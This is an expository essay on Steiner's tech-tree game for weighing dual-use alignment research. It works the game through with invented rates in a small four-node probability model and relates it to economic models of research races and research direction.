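| 300 | Alignment workers | The same |
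| 50 | Robustness papers at ICML 2022 | A rough count that anyone could check |
| 10 | Effective crowd for work relevant to superintelligence | His own "guesstimate" |

The estimate of one fiftieth is too high, since robustness researchers also publish elsewhere and in other years. One commenter added that the figure of 300 covers only publicly known alignment researchers, and suspected that a lot more work goes on in secret. Another asked, somewhat sarcastically, whether he had any reason to think so. If the first commenter were right, the crowd of 10 might also be too small.

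The conclusion holds even with fairly large errors, however. If the effective crowd were 100 instead of 10, one more researcher would still add about 1%, which is thousands of times more than one part in 300,000. But the argument would fail if the rest of the field changed its goals. Steiner's crowd is small because most AI research in 2023 wasn't aimed at superintelligence. In June 2025, a post that linked to the game and advised software engineers never to work at a frontier AI company described self-improving AI leading to superintelligence as the strategic goal of every such company. If that's even roughly true, the crowd is now far larger than 10, and a safety researcher's accidental help to it matters less than it did.

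Having so few people also has an upside. If ten people do most of the work that matters to superintelligence, an eleventh who picks the right nodes can make a real difference to yellow.

### What the game recommends

Steiner thinks doing nothing is usually a mistake. Most useful research has some dual use, and people who want to improve the future have to accept that. He makes an exception for the case where every path to yellow would unlock red much earlier. The best anyone could do then is stop and gain a few more months.

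A commenter suggested that the exception might be the actual situation. He had argued elsewhere that no method can contain a self-sufficient AI in the long run, and that its components would eventually converge on killing everyone whatever its designers did. If he is right, no yellow nodes really exist, and research of any kind brings only red closer. The game can represent such a world, but choosing between nodes there is pointless, and players have only political moves left, such as persuading the others to stop. Steiner's strategies therefore assume, without argument, that some yellow node exists and that people can reach it in time.

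He also rejects the policy of never holding back. He thinks that for important decisions a player should look a few steps ahead, and should sometimes refuse to research a technology even if its immediate effects look safe and profitable. This applies most to research that is only a step towards alignment. He suggests listing the parts of the graph that the result is likely to affect and writing short stories about both its intended use and its dual use.

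These stories are easy to slant. A comment on *A note about differential technological development* points out that most of the ways a project might help alignment haven't happened yet, so a clever person can argue for either conclusion, and people want to conclude that their own work is good. Steiner doesn't offer a remedy, though writing the story of the bad outcome as vividly as the good one may help a little.

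Most alignment researchers already think inaction is wrong. *The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded researchers, of whom about 70% disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities. The answers don't show how many would drop a project for that reason. Steiner thinks the right advice depends on the listener. He thinks machine-learning researchers who heard about alignment two months ago need to hear more about when to be cautious, while readers of LessWrong, the forum where he posted, need to hear more about when to go ahead.

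He also recommends looking for good side effects. Prestigious publications attract funding and make neutral researchers interested in alignment. Work that connects with mainstream research on privacy or ethics can have these effects without bringing unaligned AI much closer, and he sees no harm in others finding it useful.

### Hoarded research

Steiner expects his views on secrecy to draw the most disagreement. He says that if it would be bad for other people to know a result, the main lesson is not to do the research. Keeping finished work secret makes sense, in his view, if the researcher has learned something surprising or had a change of mind, and it will become more attractive as organisations get close to superintelligence. Until then, he thinks even the largest organisations should work to advance society's graph as a whole, because secrets lose their value quickly. He considers the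 strategic case for unpublished research at organisations such as MIRI and Anthropic "pretty weak".

He gives little evidence for the claim about value, beyond mentioning a debate at the time about whether leading AI companies had a "moat", or lasting advantage. The estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier fits with what he says, if that lag is a rough guide to how long a secret lasts. But a few months could be enough for a player close to yellow, so even a short-lived secret might be worth keeping near the end.

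A commenter raised a different worry about withholding: it can leave safety researchers uninformed while capability researchers keep talking to each other. He and some others had expected programs like AgentGPT, which let a language model work towards a goal by itself, but many people in alignment seemed surprised when they arrived. This is a serious problem for weak players in particular, whose whole strategy depends on predicting where the dominant paradigm will go. The commenter still thought that, on balance, the existing policies of caution should stay. Sharing risky results within a trusted circle, as Gooen and Shovelain had suggested, would keep some of the benefit of caution and reduce the surprise.

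### What later writers did with it

Some readers wanted LessWrong to pin the post to its front page indefinitely, while one later commenter valued it but asked for longer and deeper treatments of the subject. LessWrong holds an annual vote on which older posts have lasted best. Its users wrote 6,264 posts in 2023 and nominated 662 of them, according to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*. Steiner's post came 130th, outside the 50 that the site displays as the best of the year.

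Other writers linked to the game for at least two years, mostly to support points of their own. The usual way to compare research programmes is to multiply a problem's scale by how neglected and how solvable it is. *Assessment of AI safety agendas*, from December 2023, proposes also accounting for uncertainty about whether the impact will be good or bad. A comment there cites a calculator from the research group Rethink Priorities. Its placeholder values for a large project against misaligned AI are a 97.3% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 30% chance that it's harmful. The project came out negative under nearly all of the calculator's alternative ways of weighing risk. Because the inputs are placeholders, this shows only how much the result depends on the chance of harm.

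A September 2024 reply to *The case for a negative alignment tax* linked to the game and extended its distinction between local and final effects. An alignment tax is the extra effort or lost performance involved in making an AI safe. The reply distinguished how much usefulness an AI loses, on average, to alignment work from how much harder it is to reach the nearest friendly transformative AI than the nearest dangerous one. The first can be negative, because alignment makes products better, while the second stays positive. In the game, this means alignment research unlocks many green nodes but red is still closer than yellow. The post's side accepted the distinction but hoped for methods so useful that anyone who wanted the most capable AI would adopt them, which would draw even the hasty players towards yellow.

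Logan Riggs, whom Steiner had thanked for conversations about the post, applied the framework to Anthropic's release of Claude 3 in *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative?* (Riggs, 2024). Riggs argued that more capable AI isn't bad in itself, since better coding and mathematics could help automate alignment research, and that the release was unlikely to make OpenAI hurry. Riggs left fuller discussion of tech trees for later posts. The 2025 post against working at frontier companies took a much darker view of them, arguing that they quickly turn whatever their safety teams discover into better products. Neither post draws a graph, and they disagree about what the other players will do with a new node.

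## The tech-tree game worked through with numbers

Steiner's advice to strong and weak players in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* has no equations, so readers can't use it to calculate how much a player gains by doing things in a different order or keeping a result secret. This section uses a four-node version of the game, which is small enough to solve by hand. This version is only an illustration, not Steiner's own, and all its rates are invented.

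### Races between random waiting times

If a node's unlocking rate stays constant at r per year, the chance that it's still locked after t years is e^(−rt), and the average wait is 1/r years. Such exponential waiting times are memoryless, which means that a group that has searched without success for three years is no more likely to succeed next year than a group that starts today. *Review of the exponential distribution* (Sigman, 2016) proves that no other continuous waiting time has this property.

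It makes races easy to calculate. In a very short interval, each of two independent events has a chance of happening proportional to its rate, and the chance that both happen is negligible. An event's chance of coming first is therefore its share of the total rate, as in the earlier arithmetic on differential progress. In Sigman's example, an office monitor fails at a rate of 0.25 a year and a home monitor at 0.5, so the office monitor breaks first with probability 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or one third.

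When one race follows another, the probabilities multiply. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Competing Exponentials* (2013) explains that the remaining processes start afresh after the first arrival, so what happens next is independent of which came first. With three equally fast runners, the chance of one particular finishing order is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, which matches a count of six equally likely orders.

### The board and the rule

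The four nodes are a shared technique A, a safety method B, red and yellow. Red requires A, and yellow requires both A and B. These are hard prerequisites, so a group's rate of unlocking a node is zero until the group has everything the node requires. The rest of the world unlocks A at a rate of 1 a year, publishes it, and then unlocks red at 0.5 a year. It never works on B or yellow. The safety-focused actor works on one node at a time, at rate s. One variation below softens red's dependence on A.

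Three values of s will do. At 0.25 the actor is weak and needs four years per node on average. At 2 it needs six months, and at 4 it needs three months. Once A is public, the world is working on red at 0.5 a year, and the actor completes any one step before red appears with probability

q = s/(s + 0.5)

which is 1/3 for the weak actor, 4/5 at s = 2 and 8/9 at s = 4. The weak actor is in the position of Sigman's office monitor.

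### Four ways to play

If the actor starts with A and publishes it, both sides end up with A no matter who finds it first. The actor must then complete two more steps, B and yellow, before the world completes red. The chance of this is q × q, or q², which is 1/9 for the weak actor.

It might instead start with B. The actor finds B before the world finds A with probability s/(1 + s). It then needs A, and it can either wait for the world to find it or find it and publish it. After that only yellow is left, so the chance is q. If the world finds A first, which has probability 1/(1 + s), the actor has two steps left and the chance is q², as before. Adding the two cases gives

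(sq + q²)/(1 + s)

Waiting and publishing give the same odds because the race to red begins only when A is public. Publishing just makes it begin sooner.

A third possibility is to do B first and then look for A in secret. It's easiest to work backwards. Suppose that the actor has both A and B and the world has neither. The actor completes yellow before the world finds A with probability s/(1 + s). Otherwise the world catches up on A and the actor's chance is q. Its overall chance from this position is

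v = (s + q)/(1 + s)

One step earlier, the actor has B and nobody has A. If the actor finds A first, its chance becomes v, and if the world does, it becomes q. So the chance from there is

w = (sv + q)/(1 + s)

At the start, either the actor finds B first and reaches w, or the world finds A first and leaves the actor with q². The total is (sw + q²)/(1 + s). For the weak actor, v is 46.7%, w is 36.0% and the total is 16.1%.

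Finally, the actor could take a separate route to yellow that has three steps of its own and never uses the world's A. Let P(n) be its chance with n steps left while the world is still looking for A. Either the actor completes a step first and has n − 1 left, or the world finds A and the actor has to complete all n steps before red:

P(n) = [s × P(n − 1) + qⁿ]/(1 + s), with P(0) = 1

For the weak actor P(1) is 46.7%, P(2) is 18.2% and P(3), the answer, is 6.6%.

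| Strategy | s = 0.25 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, openly | 11.1% | 64.0% | 79.0% |
| B first, then wait for A or publish it | 15.6% | 74.7% | 86.9% |
| B first, then A in secret | 16.1% | 80.6% | 92.6% |
| Separate three-step route | 6.6% | 72.8% | 89.3% |

### Order, secrecy and detours

Working openly on A is no better for the actor than doing nothing until the world finds it, because the actor's chance is q² whoever finds A. The actor's help also starts the race to red earlier. If the actor instead works on B before A is public, red can't arrive during that time.

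Secrecy adds half a percentage point for the weak actor and about six points for the other two. At s = 4, it cuts the chance of red from 13.1% to 7.4%. The weak actor gains less because a secret A is useful only until the world finds A for itself, which takes a year on average, and an actor that needs four years per node will rarely finish anything in that time. This supports Steiner's view that withholding results mainly helps players who are already strong.

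Letting the actor do A first but keep it secret separates the value of secrecy from the value of order. This gives 12.5%, 77.0% and 91.0% at the three speeds. Choosing the right order helps the weak actor more than secrecy does, while secrecy helps the strong actors more, though doing both is always best. The model overstates the value of secrecy because the actor gives up no money or prestige by keeping A secret, and if A leaks, its odds only fall back to what they would have been had it published.

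The separate route is bad for the weak actor because the actor gives up the one step that somebody else would have done for it. The route beats waiting only once s reaches about 2.5, and even then it doesn't beat secret work on A. The secret plan also has three steps, but the actor doesn't have to complete one of them itself if the world publishes A in the meantime. The separate route makes sense for an actor that is very fast but can't keep a secret.

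### When the shared technique speeds up research

The next table keeps s at 0.25 and the strategy of doing B first and then waiting for A, but changes what A does.

| Change | Chance of yellow |
|---|---|
| None | 15.6% |
| The world can also find red without A, at 0.1 a year | 13.8% |
| A doubles the world's speed toward red | 7.2% |
| A doubles the safety-focused actor's speed | 30.0% |
| A doubles both speeds | 15.6%, but sooner |

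In the 13.8% case A is a soft prerequisite of red, and finding it raises the rate from 0.1 to 0.5. Red can now arrive during the first race, so the total rate there is 1.35 instead of 1.25, and also while the actor waits for A, which comes before red with probability 1/1.1. The chance is

(0.25 × q/1.1 + q²)/1.35

Waiting now has a small downside. If the actor helps to find A and publishes it, the chance goes up only very slightly, to 13.9%, because most of the danger still comes through A.

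The other rows concern a technique that speeds up research, as an AI that does research would. If A doubles the world's speed toward red, q falls from 1/3 to 1/5. If it doubles the actor's speed, q rises to 1/2. If it doubles both, q stays at 1/3, but the average time until somebody reaches red or yellow falls from 2.7 years to 1.8. Because only the ratio of the two speeds matters, a technique that makes the world ten times as fast and the actor five times as fast gives 7.2%, the same as one that doubles the world's speed and leaves the actor's unchanged.

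*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to forecast whether AI researchers would speed up safety or capabilities research more. It rates five areas of each on seven factors that affect how easily AI could speed them up, such as how long the tasks are and how clearly a researcher can tell success from failure. The weighted averages are 5.21 for safety and 6.45 for capabilities. The author expects most capabilities areas to become ten times faster before safety research does, in large part because their feedback is clearer. The exception is the search for better pre-training algorithms, which needs so much computing power that extra labour helps less.

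The author thought about this for roughly a week and asks readers to take it lightly. A commenter disagreed about the length of tasks. He argued that once AI systems can do work that takes hours but not months, measuring progress in capabilities will become slow, while many areas of alignment will still have short tasks. The scores also rank the areas without measuring speeds, so they can't go into the formula. But the forecast includes a scenario in which capabilities research speeds up tenfold in 2030 and alignment only in 2032, and the game can model a similar gap. If A made the world move toward red ten times as fast and did nothing for the actor, the weak actor's chance would be 1.1%, and the chance for an actor with s = 2 would fall from 74.7% to 21.8%. The world would then take about ten weeks on average to get from A to red, so help that arrived two years later would almost always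 be too late.

People who want to speed up safety work selectively are aiming for the 30% row. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* mentions one project with this aim, which would measure and improve language models' conceptual reasoning.

An actor could also build its own research tool before doing anything else. Suppose the tool takes as long to find as any other node and doubles the speed of whoever has it. The actor looks for the tool, then B, then waits for A. If A arrives before the tool, the actor gives up on the tool and goes straight to B.

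| Strategy | s = 0.25 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B first, no tool | 15.6% | 74.7% | 86.9% |
| Private tool, then B | 15.6% | 79.3% | 90.6% |
| Tool that the whole world gets at once, then B | 12.0% | 71.1% | 85.3% |

A private tool helps a strong actor but makes no difference to the weak one, which usually runs out of time before the tool saves as much time as it took to develop. If the tool leaks, everyone speeds up equally and the actor has lost the time it could have spent on B. Equal acceleration doesn't change the odds when it takes no work to get, but it isn't worth spending time on.

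### Less luck

Economists' dynamic models of patent races also commonly assume memoryless processes, which have exponential waiting times, according to *Competition and Sequential Research and Development* (2025). This assumption is convenient, but it gives the weak player a substantial chance of early success. An exponential waiting time is more likely to end in the first year than in any later year, so even an actor that needs four years on average has a 22% chance of success in the first year.

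A standard remedy is to split each step into phases. *A Kronecker Algebra Formulation for Markov Activity Networks with Phase-Type Distributions* (Angius, Horváth and Urgo, 2021) calls the exponential assumption limiting, especially for industrial processes, and replaces each exponential time with a set of linked exponential delays. With enough phases, these can approximate any distribution of positive times. In the tech-tree game, the simplest change is to give each step two phases in a row, each taking half as long on average as the original step. The average total time stays the same, but very short and very long times become rarer.

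| Strategy | s = 0.25 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first, openly, one phase per step | 11.1% | 64.0% | 79.0% |
| A first, openly, two phases per step | 4.5% | 73.7% | 90.2% |
| B first, then wait, one phase per step | 15.6% | 74.7% | 86.9% |
| B first, then wait, two phases per step | 8.4% | 86.7% | 96.1% |

The faster side now wins more often. Without randomness, the weak actor would always lose, since it would need eight years for B and yellow while the world needed three for A and red. Order still matters, and it matters more for the weak actor than before, because starting with B now nearly doubles its chance of winning.

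Some work also has a minimum duration, which exponential times can't represent. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) study races in which the competitors' technologies produce results only after a delay. Suppose yellow requires six months of testing that nobody can shorten, while red requires none. The world can find red during those months, which multiplies the actor's chance under either open strategy by e^(−0.25), or 0.78. With B first, this lowers the chance of an actor with s = 4 from 86.9% to 67.7%, a bigger loss than it would suffer by doing A first.

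Real groups also learn from work that hasn't succeeded yet. In the model of Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, a firm's rate of discovery is

λ × current effort + γ × (accumulated knowledge)^ψ

If γ is zero, past effort is useless and the model becomes memoryless. If γ is positive, a firm that has built up knowledge can reduce its effort a little, and the firm that is behind eventually works harder than the leader. So a lead in the tech-tree game may be less secure than the fixed rates imply.

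### What project planners know about random times

Project planners have written extensively about graphs like this one. In a PERT (program evaluation and review technique) network, arrows connect each activity to the ones that must come before it, and each activity takes a random time. *Markov and Markov-Regenerative pert Networks* models a network with independent, exponentially distributed times as a Markov chain, a process that jumps between states at rates that depend only on the current state. Angius and colleagues give an example with five activities, each of which is pending, running or finished. The network has 12 possible states, and each jump happens when one running activity finishes. The calculations for the tech-tree game use the same method, with the nodes each side holds as the state.

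The tech-tree game ends when somebody reaches either red or yellow, but a project ends only when everything in it is finished. A project therefore takes as long as its slowest branch, and planners who use average times tend to underestimate how long it will take. Suppose that two teams work in parallel on two prerequisites, each of which takes a year on average. If the times are exponentially distributed, it takes a year and a half on average for both to be ready. *On the Expected Duration of PERT Type Networks* offers two estimates that are better than the one based on average times, but both are still too low. Someone planning a yellow node with several hard prerequisites should expect to underestimate the time in the same way.

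The exact calculation soon becomes impractical as the graph grows. *Project Makespan Estimation* (2017) reports a proof by Hagstrom that no algorithm can compute the expected completion time of every such network in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. It also describes a comparison by Yao and Chu on 20 networks with 135 activities each. Classic PERT took 0.12 seconds but missed the average completion time by 24%. Yao and Chu's own approximation took 0.76 seconds and missed by 2.4%, while random simulation took 2,103 seconds. In *Computing project makespan distributions* (2019), Burgelman and Vanhoucke found that some published methods for exponential networks can't solve the field's standard test problems. A realistic map of AI research would need simulation or approximation, even if we knew all its rates.

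Project planning methods offer limited help with research. *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis* explains that most network models assume that planners know all the required activities in advance and that one activity's duration doesn't influence another's. Both assumptions are doubtful for research. If A proves harder than expected for the world, it will probably prove harder for the safety-focused actor too, so a secret search for A is likely to be slow in the same cases where there would be most time to use it.

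### When B may be impossible

Uncertainty about the graph matters most when a node might not exist. If there is only a 50% chance that method B is possible, every chance in the first three rows of the strategy table halves. Even a small doubt can change the ranking. At s = 2, waiting for A beats the separate route by 74.7% to 72.8%. If the separate route is certain to exist, a 5% chance that B is impossible reverses that order by lowering the figure for waiting to 70.9%.

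The weak actor can learn about whether B is possible as it works. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2016) models two firms that compete over two stages without knowing whether the first is solvable. Each month without a solution makes it less likely that the first stage is solvable. Similarly, if the weak actor starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that B is possible, it should lower that to 27% after four years without success. In the basic game, it ignores this evidence and carries on.

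It would be better to have another route to switch to. *Project planning with alternative technologies in uncertain environments*, by Creemers, De Reyck and Leus, models projects in which activities can fail and several technologies could reach the same goal. Its algorithms work out which alternatives to explore and when. This suggests that a separate route could be a useful reserve even for an actor that would be foolish to take it first.

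### Rivals who hide things or change course

The game assumes that the world publishes A immediately. In Song and Zhao's model, a firm does this only if it solves the first stage early. A firm that succeeds later keeps quiet, because its competitor is close to concluding that the problem is unsolvable and giving up. So silence from other laboratories is weak evidence that they have found nothing.

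The weak actor depends heavily on other people's openness. If the world keeps A secret, the actor has to find A, B and yellow by itself, and its chance falls from 15.6% to 6.6%, the same as on the separate route. The world could well keep A secret. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models firms that can look for an intermediate technology that would speed up the final product. In the model, firms conceal their discoveries when the prize for winning is very large and they have strong legal rights to go on using technology they discovered in secret, and this slows the whole field down.

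Their model also lets competitors change course. To use invented numbers, suppose that firms can finish a product in two years on average with the old technology, or spend a year on average finding a new one and then finish in six months on average. While neither has the new technology, both should look for it. But once one firm is known to have it, the other has a 17% chance of winning if it keeps looking and a 20% chance if it falls back on the old technology, so it falls back. In the tech-tree game, the old technology could be the slow path to red that doesn't use A. A safety-focused actor that announced a faster technique without sharing it might push its competitors onto that path. The game leaves out this danger because its rates are fixed.

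*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models open contests in which everybody can see the best solution so far. Participants copy it and try small changes, so records fall faster than they would if the leaders kept their solutions secret. The paper tests this on competitions that had both an open phase and a phase without disclosure. If the same holds for AI research, publishing A would give the world a prerequisite and also lead many more people to work on improving A, which would probably raise the world's rate toward red above 0.5.

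## Which line of research competitors choose: the Bryan and Lemus model

The four-node game fixes what the rest of the world works on, but real competitors choose their projects, and their choices depend on what everyone else is doing. In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) study this choice for profit-seeking firms. They ask whether firms work on the right inventions, separately from whether they do enough research. They find that firms race to discover easy projects that are less valuable, and that they work on difficult projects if they can keep a larger share of the value. Both are distortions.

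### States, projects and payoffs

Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022), in *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, use a small model with two projects, a vaccine and a drug for the same disease. The state of the model is the list of inventions that already exist. When neither exists, the vaccine is worth 10 and the drug 6. Once either exists, the other is worth half as much, because a partly vaccinated population needs less treatment and good treatment makes vaccination less urgent. Inventing the vaccine first and then the drug therefore yields 10 + 3 = 13, while the reverse order yields 6 + 5 = 11.

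Each firm pays a fixed cost to enter. It then has one unit of research effort, which it can divide between the projects and move at any time. Discovery times are exponentially distributed, as in the four-node game, and a firm's discovery rate on a project is its effort multiplied by the project's ease. The firm that makes an invention collects its full social value, and then all the firms work on the remaining project.

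An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no firm can do better by changing only its own. Bryan and colleagues compare it with the choices of a planner who directs all the firms to maximize total value, with later payoffs counting less than earlier ones.

In this small model, one invention changes how much the other is worth but not how fast anyone can find it. According to Hopenhayn and Squintani's *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021), the broader 2017 framework also covers sequential innovation, where one invention makes the next possible. Arrows in a technology graph represent the same relationship.

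### Racing toward the easy project

Suppose that a firm working alone would need ten years on average to find the vaccine and five to find the drug, and that the discount rate is 5% a year. (These speeds and the discount rate are invented, while the payoffs are those of Bryan and colleagues.) Leaving out entry costs, the expected payoffs are:

| Number of firms | Payoff to each if all start with the vaccine | Payoff to one firm that starts with the drug instead |
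|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.27 | 7.47 |
| 2 | 5.07 | 4.95 |
| 3 | 3.65 | 3.71 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 1.36 |

A single firm starts with the vaccine. With two firms, both starting with the vaccine is an equilibrium, and so is both starting with the drug. With three firms, each does better starting with the drug whatever the others do, so all three start with it and get 3.16 each instead of 3.65.

A firm that switches has a better chance of collecting the first payoff. If it succeeds, it also halves the value of the vaccine, but most of that loss falls on its competitors. In the condition for everyone to stay on the vaccine, Bryan and colleagues find that competition adds this temptation to switch:

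(number of firms − 1) × (drug's rate × drug's value − vaccine's rate × vaccine's value)

Here the second bracket is 0.2 × 6 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.2, so the temptation grows by 0.2 with each firm after the first. The planner's preference for the vaccine, in the same units, never exceeds 0.4.

As more firms enter a field, each cares more about being first, because it expects only a small share of anything that comes after the first discovery. A planner with enough researchers would instead choose projects by value and ignore difficulty, since even a hard project would take little time. Higher payoffs attract more firms, so a field that becomes more lucrative can move faster but in a worse direction.

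### Favouring value that a firm can keep

The other distortion can occur without competitors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one firm can develop either an open method or a proprietary product. The method takes a year on average and is worth 10 to society, but 8 of that goes to others who build on it. The product takes two years and is worth 6, all of which the firm keeps.

| | Value to society per year of work | Value to the firm per year of work |
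|---|---|---|
| Open method | 10 | 2 |
| Proprietary product | 3 | 3 |

The firm does the product before the method, even though the product is harder and less valuable. If the firm kept half the value of each project, it would start with the method. The distortion therefore comes from differences in how much of each project's value the firm can keep, not from low rewards alone.

These differences are hard to remove. Bryan and Williams (2021) point out in *Innovation* that no patent can cover ideas that an invention merely inspired, and that trained employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. They cite estimates that research is worth at least twice as much to society as to the firms that pay for it.

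Racing to finish first pushes firms toward easy projects, but wanting to keep the value of what they invent can push them toward hard ones. Whether competing firms are too cautious or too ambitious therefore depends on which projects are available.

### Why patents and prizes can fail

A prize equal to an invention's social value doesn't always prevent a race. Firms in the vaccine example already get this much, and three of them still race to the drug. Doubling every payoff wouldn't help either, because switching would then pay 7.42 instead of 7.30, and the extra money would attract more firms. Bryan and colleagues make the same objection to patent buyouts, in which a government buys a patent so that everyone can use the invention. They argue that buyouts prevent monopoly pricing but worsen the race.

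The right reward for the drug depends on whether firms could have made the vaccine first. If they could have, the drug should have earned less or the vaccine more. If the vaccine was never feasible, the drug should have earned its full value. A prize that depends only on the drug pays the same in both cases. Bryan and Lemus therefore conclude that an efficient policy has to take account of inventions that firms could have made but didn't. In their pre-publication abstract, reproduced on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, they add that patents and prizes may leave society worse off than no policy at all.

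Strong patents for pioneers could let the inventor of the open method keep more of its value. But Hopenhayn and Squintani report that, in the 2017 framework, such patents may themselves distort the direction of research. They reward whoever opens a field first, even if a slower route would have led further.

Bryan and colleagues are more optimistic about policies that single out the harder project. Governments can subsidise it, or allow competitors to work on it together, as Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline did on a COVID-19 vaccine in April 2020. In the example, three firms that merged their research would choose the vaccine. These policies require someone to judge in advance which project is the valuable one, but Bryan and colleagues think this is often common knowledge.

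They also recommend promising to pay a vaccine's original value even if a drug arrives first. That should help when firms have to commit to one project, but in the three-firm example it would backfire, because a firm could collect 6 for the drug and then compete for the full 10.

### Crowding the best problems

Hopenhayn and Squintani find what looks like the opposite mistake, in which too many researchers work on the most attractive problems. Their model has a fixed number of researchers and many open problems of known value. Researchers on the same problem are equally likely to win the reward, so they crowd into good problems until joining one is worth no more than joining the least attractive problem that anyone works on.

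Bryan and Lemus's simplest example has two researchers and two problems, worth 3 and 1. In each period, one researcher working alone on a problem solves it with probability 3/8, and two working on the same problem solve it with probability 1/2. Over two periods, the total expected value is 2.55 if they split up at first and 2.50 if both start on the valuable problem. But if one is already on the valuable problem, the other expects 1.25 from joining and only 0.90 from taking the lesser one, so both choose the valuable problem.

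The second researcher adds only 1/8 to the chance of solving the valuable problem but takes half the expected reward. If the problem stays unsolved, it can still be solved in the next period. A planner counts that future value in full, while a researcher who may lose the problem to somebody else counts only part of it. The full model adds a switching cost for everyone who was working on a problem when somebody else solved it.

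The main result is that competitors solve the more valuable problems too soon and leave less valuable ones for later. In a long-run version where new problems keep arriving, the market solves as many problems of each value as the planner would but spends far more on moving researchers around. This waste leaves the market no better off than if every solved problem were worth only as much as the least valuable one.

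Hopenhayn and Squintani make what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, using a distribution of innovation values based on earlier estimates. In it, the market achieves about 28% of the planner's value, or about 17% if moving between research lines is almost free. In a version where researchers can't move at all, the planner does at most about 20% better than the market. If moving is completely free and researchers don't duplicate each other's work, the distortion disappears. The size of the loss is therefore much less certain than its direction.

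Bryan and Lemus also assume free movement without duplication, so the two papers describe different distortions. They are easier to reconcile than they look, because Hopenhayn and Squintani measure a project's attractiveness by its expected return, which is value multiplied by ease, minus research costs. In the vaccine example, the drug is the more attractive project because its expected return is 1.2 a year, against 1.0 for the vaccine. In both models, firms crowd toward high immediate returns, which may come from a small, easy problem or from a large one.

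Hopenhayn and Squintani say the failure occurs because nobody owns an unsolved problem. An owner would stop hiring researchers once an extra one added too little, but a patent covers only the solution. They suggest subsidising less profitable lines of research, as governments have done with drugs for rare diseases. They also say that some prizes and academic careers may worsen the crowding by drawing researchers to a few famous problems.

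### Evidence from COVID-19

Bryan and colleagues looked for the racing effect in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, before governments began to subsidise vaccines heavily. Vaccines made up 46% of the treatments that firms started developing before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and 19% of those they started afterwards. Firms kept starting vaccine projects at about the same rate but started many more projects of other kinds, especially attempts to reuse existing drugs.

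This was partly because less experienced firms joined in. But among firms that had already worked on both vaccines and drugs for infectious diseases, the share choosing a vaccine also fell, from 76% to 51%. A regression that controls for firms' age and size shows a similar shift in this group, though it covers only 80 projects and the result is significant only at the 10% level. Public funding doesn't seem to explain the change, because vaccines and other treatments had received equal amounts by the end of the period.

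The pattern fits the racing explanation but doesn't prove it. A firm that began in April may have avoided vaccines because others had a two-month start. The model can't represent a head start because its discovery times are memoryless, meaning that time already spent on a project doesn't bring discovery any closer.

Bryan and colleagues also fitted a larger model to the data, in which firms enter one after another and can't change projects. They estimate that a planner would have had 74% more firms working on vaccines and 17% more on new compounds. Of the 74% gap, 10.2% remains if firms earn the full social value of their inventions. On these estimates, racing did some harm, but much less than firms' inability to earn that full value.

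Any such estimate has to put a value on inventions nobody made. *Crises and the Direction of Innovation* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, notes that researchers can't observe these even afterwards. The data also can't separate a project's payoff from its difficulty, so Bryan and colleagues took the difficulty from historical approval times. The rates they used imply that a single firm would need about 49 years on average to develop a vaccine and 36 to develop another treatment. If firms in early 2020 were more hopeful about vaccines than that, the estimates would change.

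*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) combines findings from several fields with rough estimates of profit margins and side effects on other people, and finds suggestive evidence that markets distort the direction of technology. This evidence concerns differences between private and social rewards, so it supports the appropriation distortion more than the racing one.

### Profit-seekers in the tech-tree game

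These papers are about markets for inventions in general and about medicines, so applying them to AI safety is an extrapolation. Steiner doesn't say which green node a profit-seeking player will try for. The economic models suggest the player will choose the one with the highest immediate private return. They also offer a reason why the world in the four-node game never works on safety method B. If everyone can copy B, whoever develops it keeps little of its value.

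More money for the whole field may therefore change the odds of a safe outcome as well as speed up research. In the earlier arithmetic, doubling every unlocking rate left those odds unchanged. But if the money also attracts new competitors, they may turn to quicker projects, and the odds will change if those projects are closer to red or to yellow.

A safety-focused actor that is behind should probably leave the most profitable nodes to others and work on results that are valuable but hard to profit from. A leader with few serious competitors has less reason to race and can take on slower projects, and joint research could let several leaders do the same. But Bryan and colleagues warn that large nonprofits working on the right project may push profit-seeking firms toward short-term ones. A well-funded, safety-focused laboratory that heads for yellow could have the same effect.

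Neither model includes a discovery that ends the game for everyone. The vaccine race stops once both products exist, and nobody is worse off than if no one had invented anything. Hopenhayn and Squintani's planner can postpone a good problem because it will still be there later. In Steiner's game, however, a yellow node is worthless once somebody has unlocked red.

A red node would also make the racing problem worse. Suppose a quick project is worth 6 to its finder but carries a 10% chance of a disaster in which each of three firms loses 30. The finder expects to gain 6 − 3 = 3, so it goes ahead. The three firms together expect to lose 3, and people outside the industry may lose far more.

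## Races that trade safety for speed: from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman to the models of 2026

Firms in Bryan and Lemus's model choose what to work on, whereas competitors in another family of models all work on the same thing and choose how carefully to do it. Each competitor has a single position in the race instead of a set of nodes, and moves more slowly if it is more careful. Many of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

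### Capability minus safety

Several teams want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. After that, only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. Its AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

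A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a competitor's victory.

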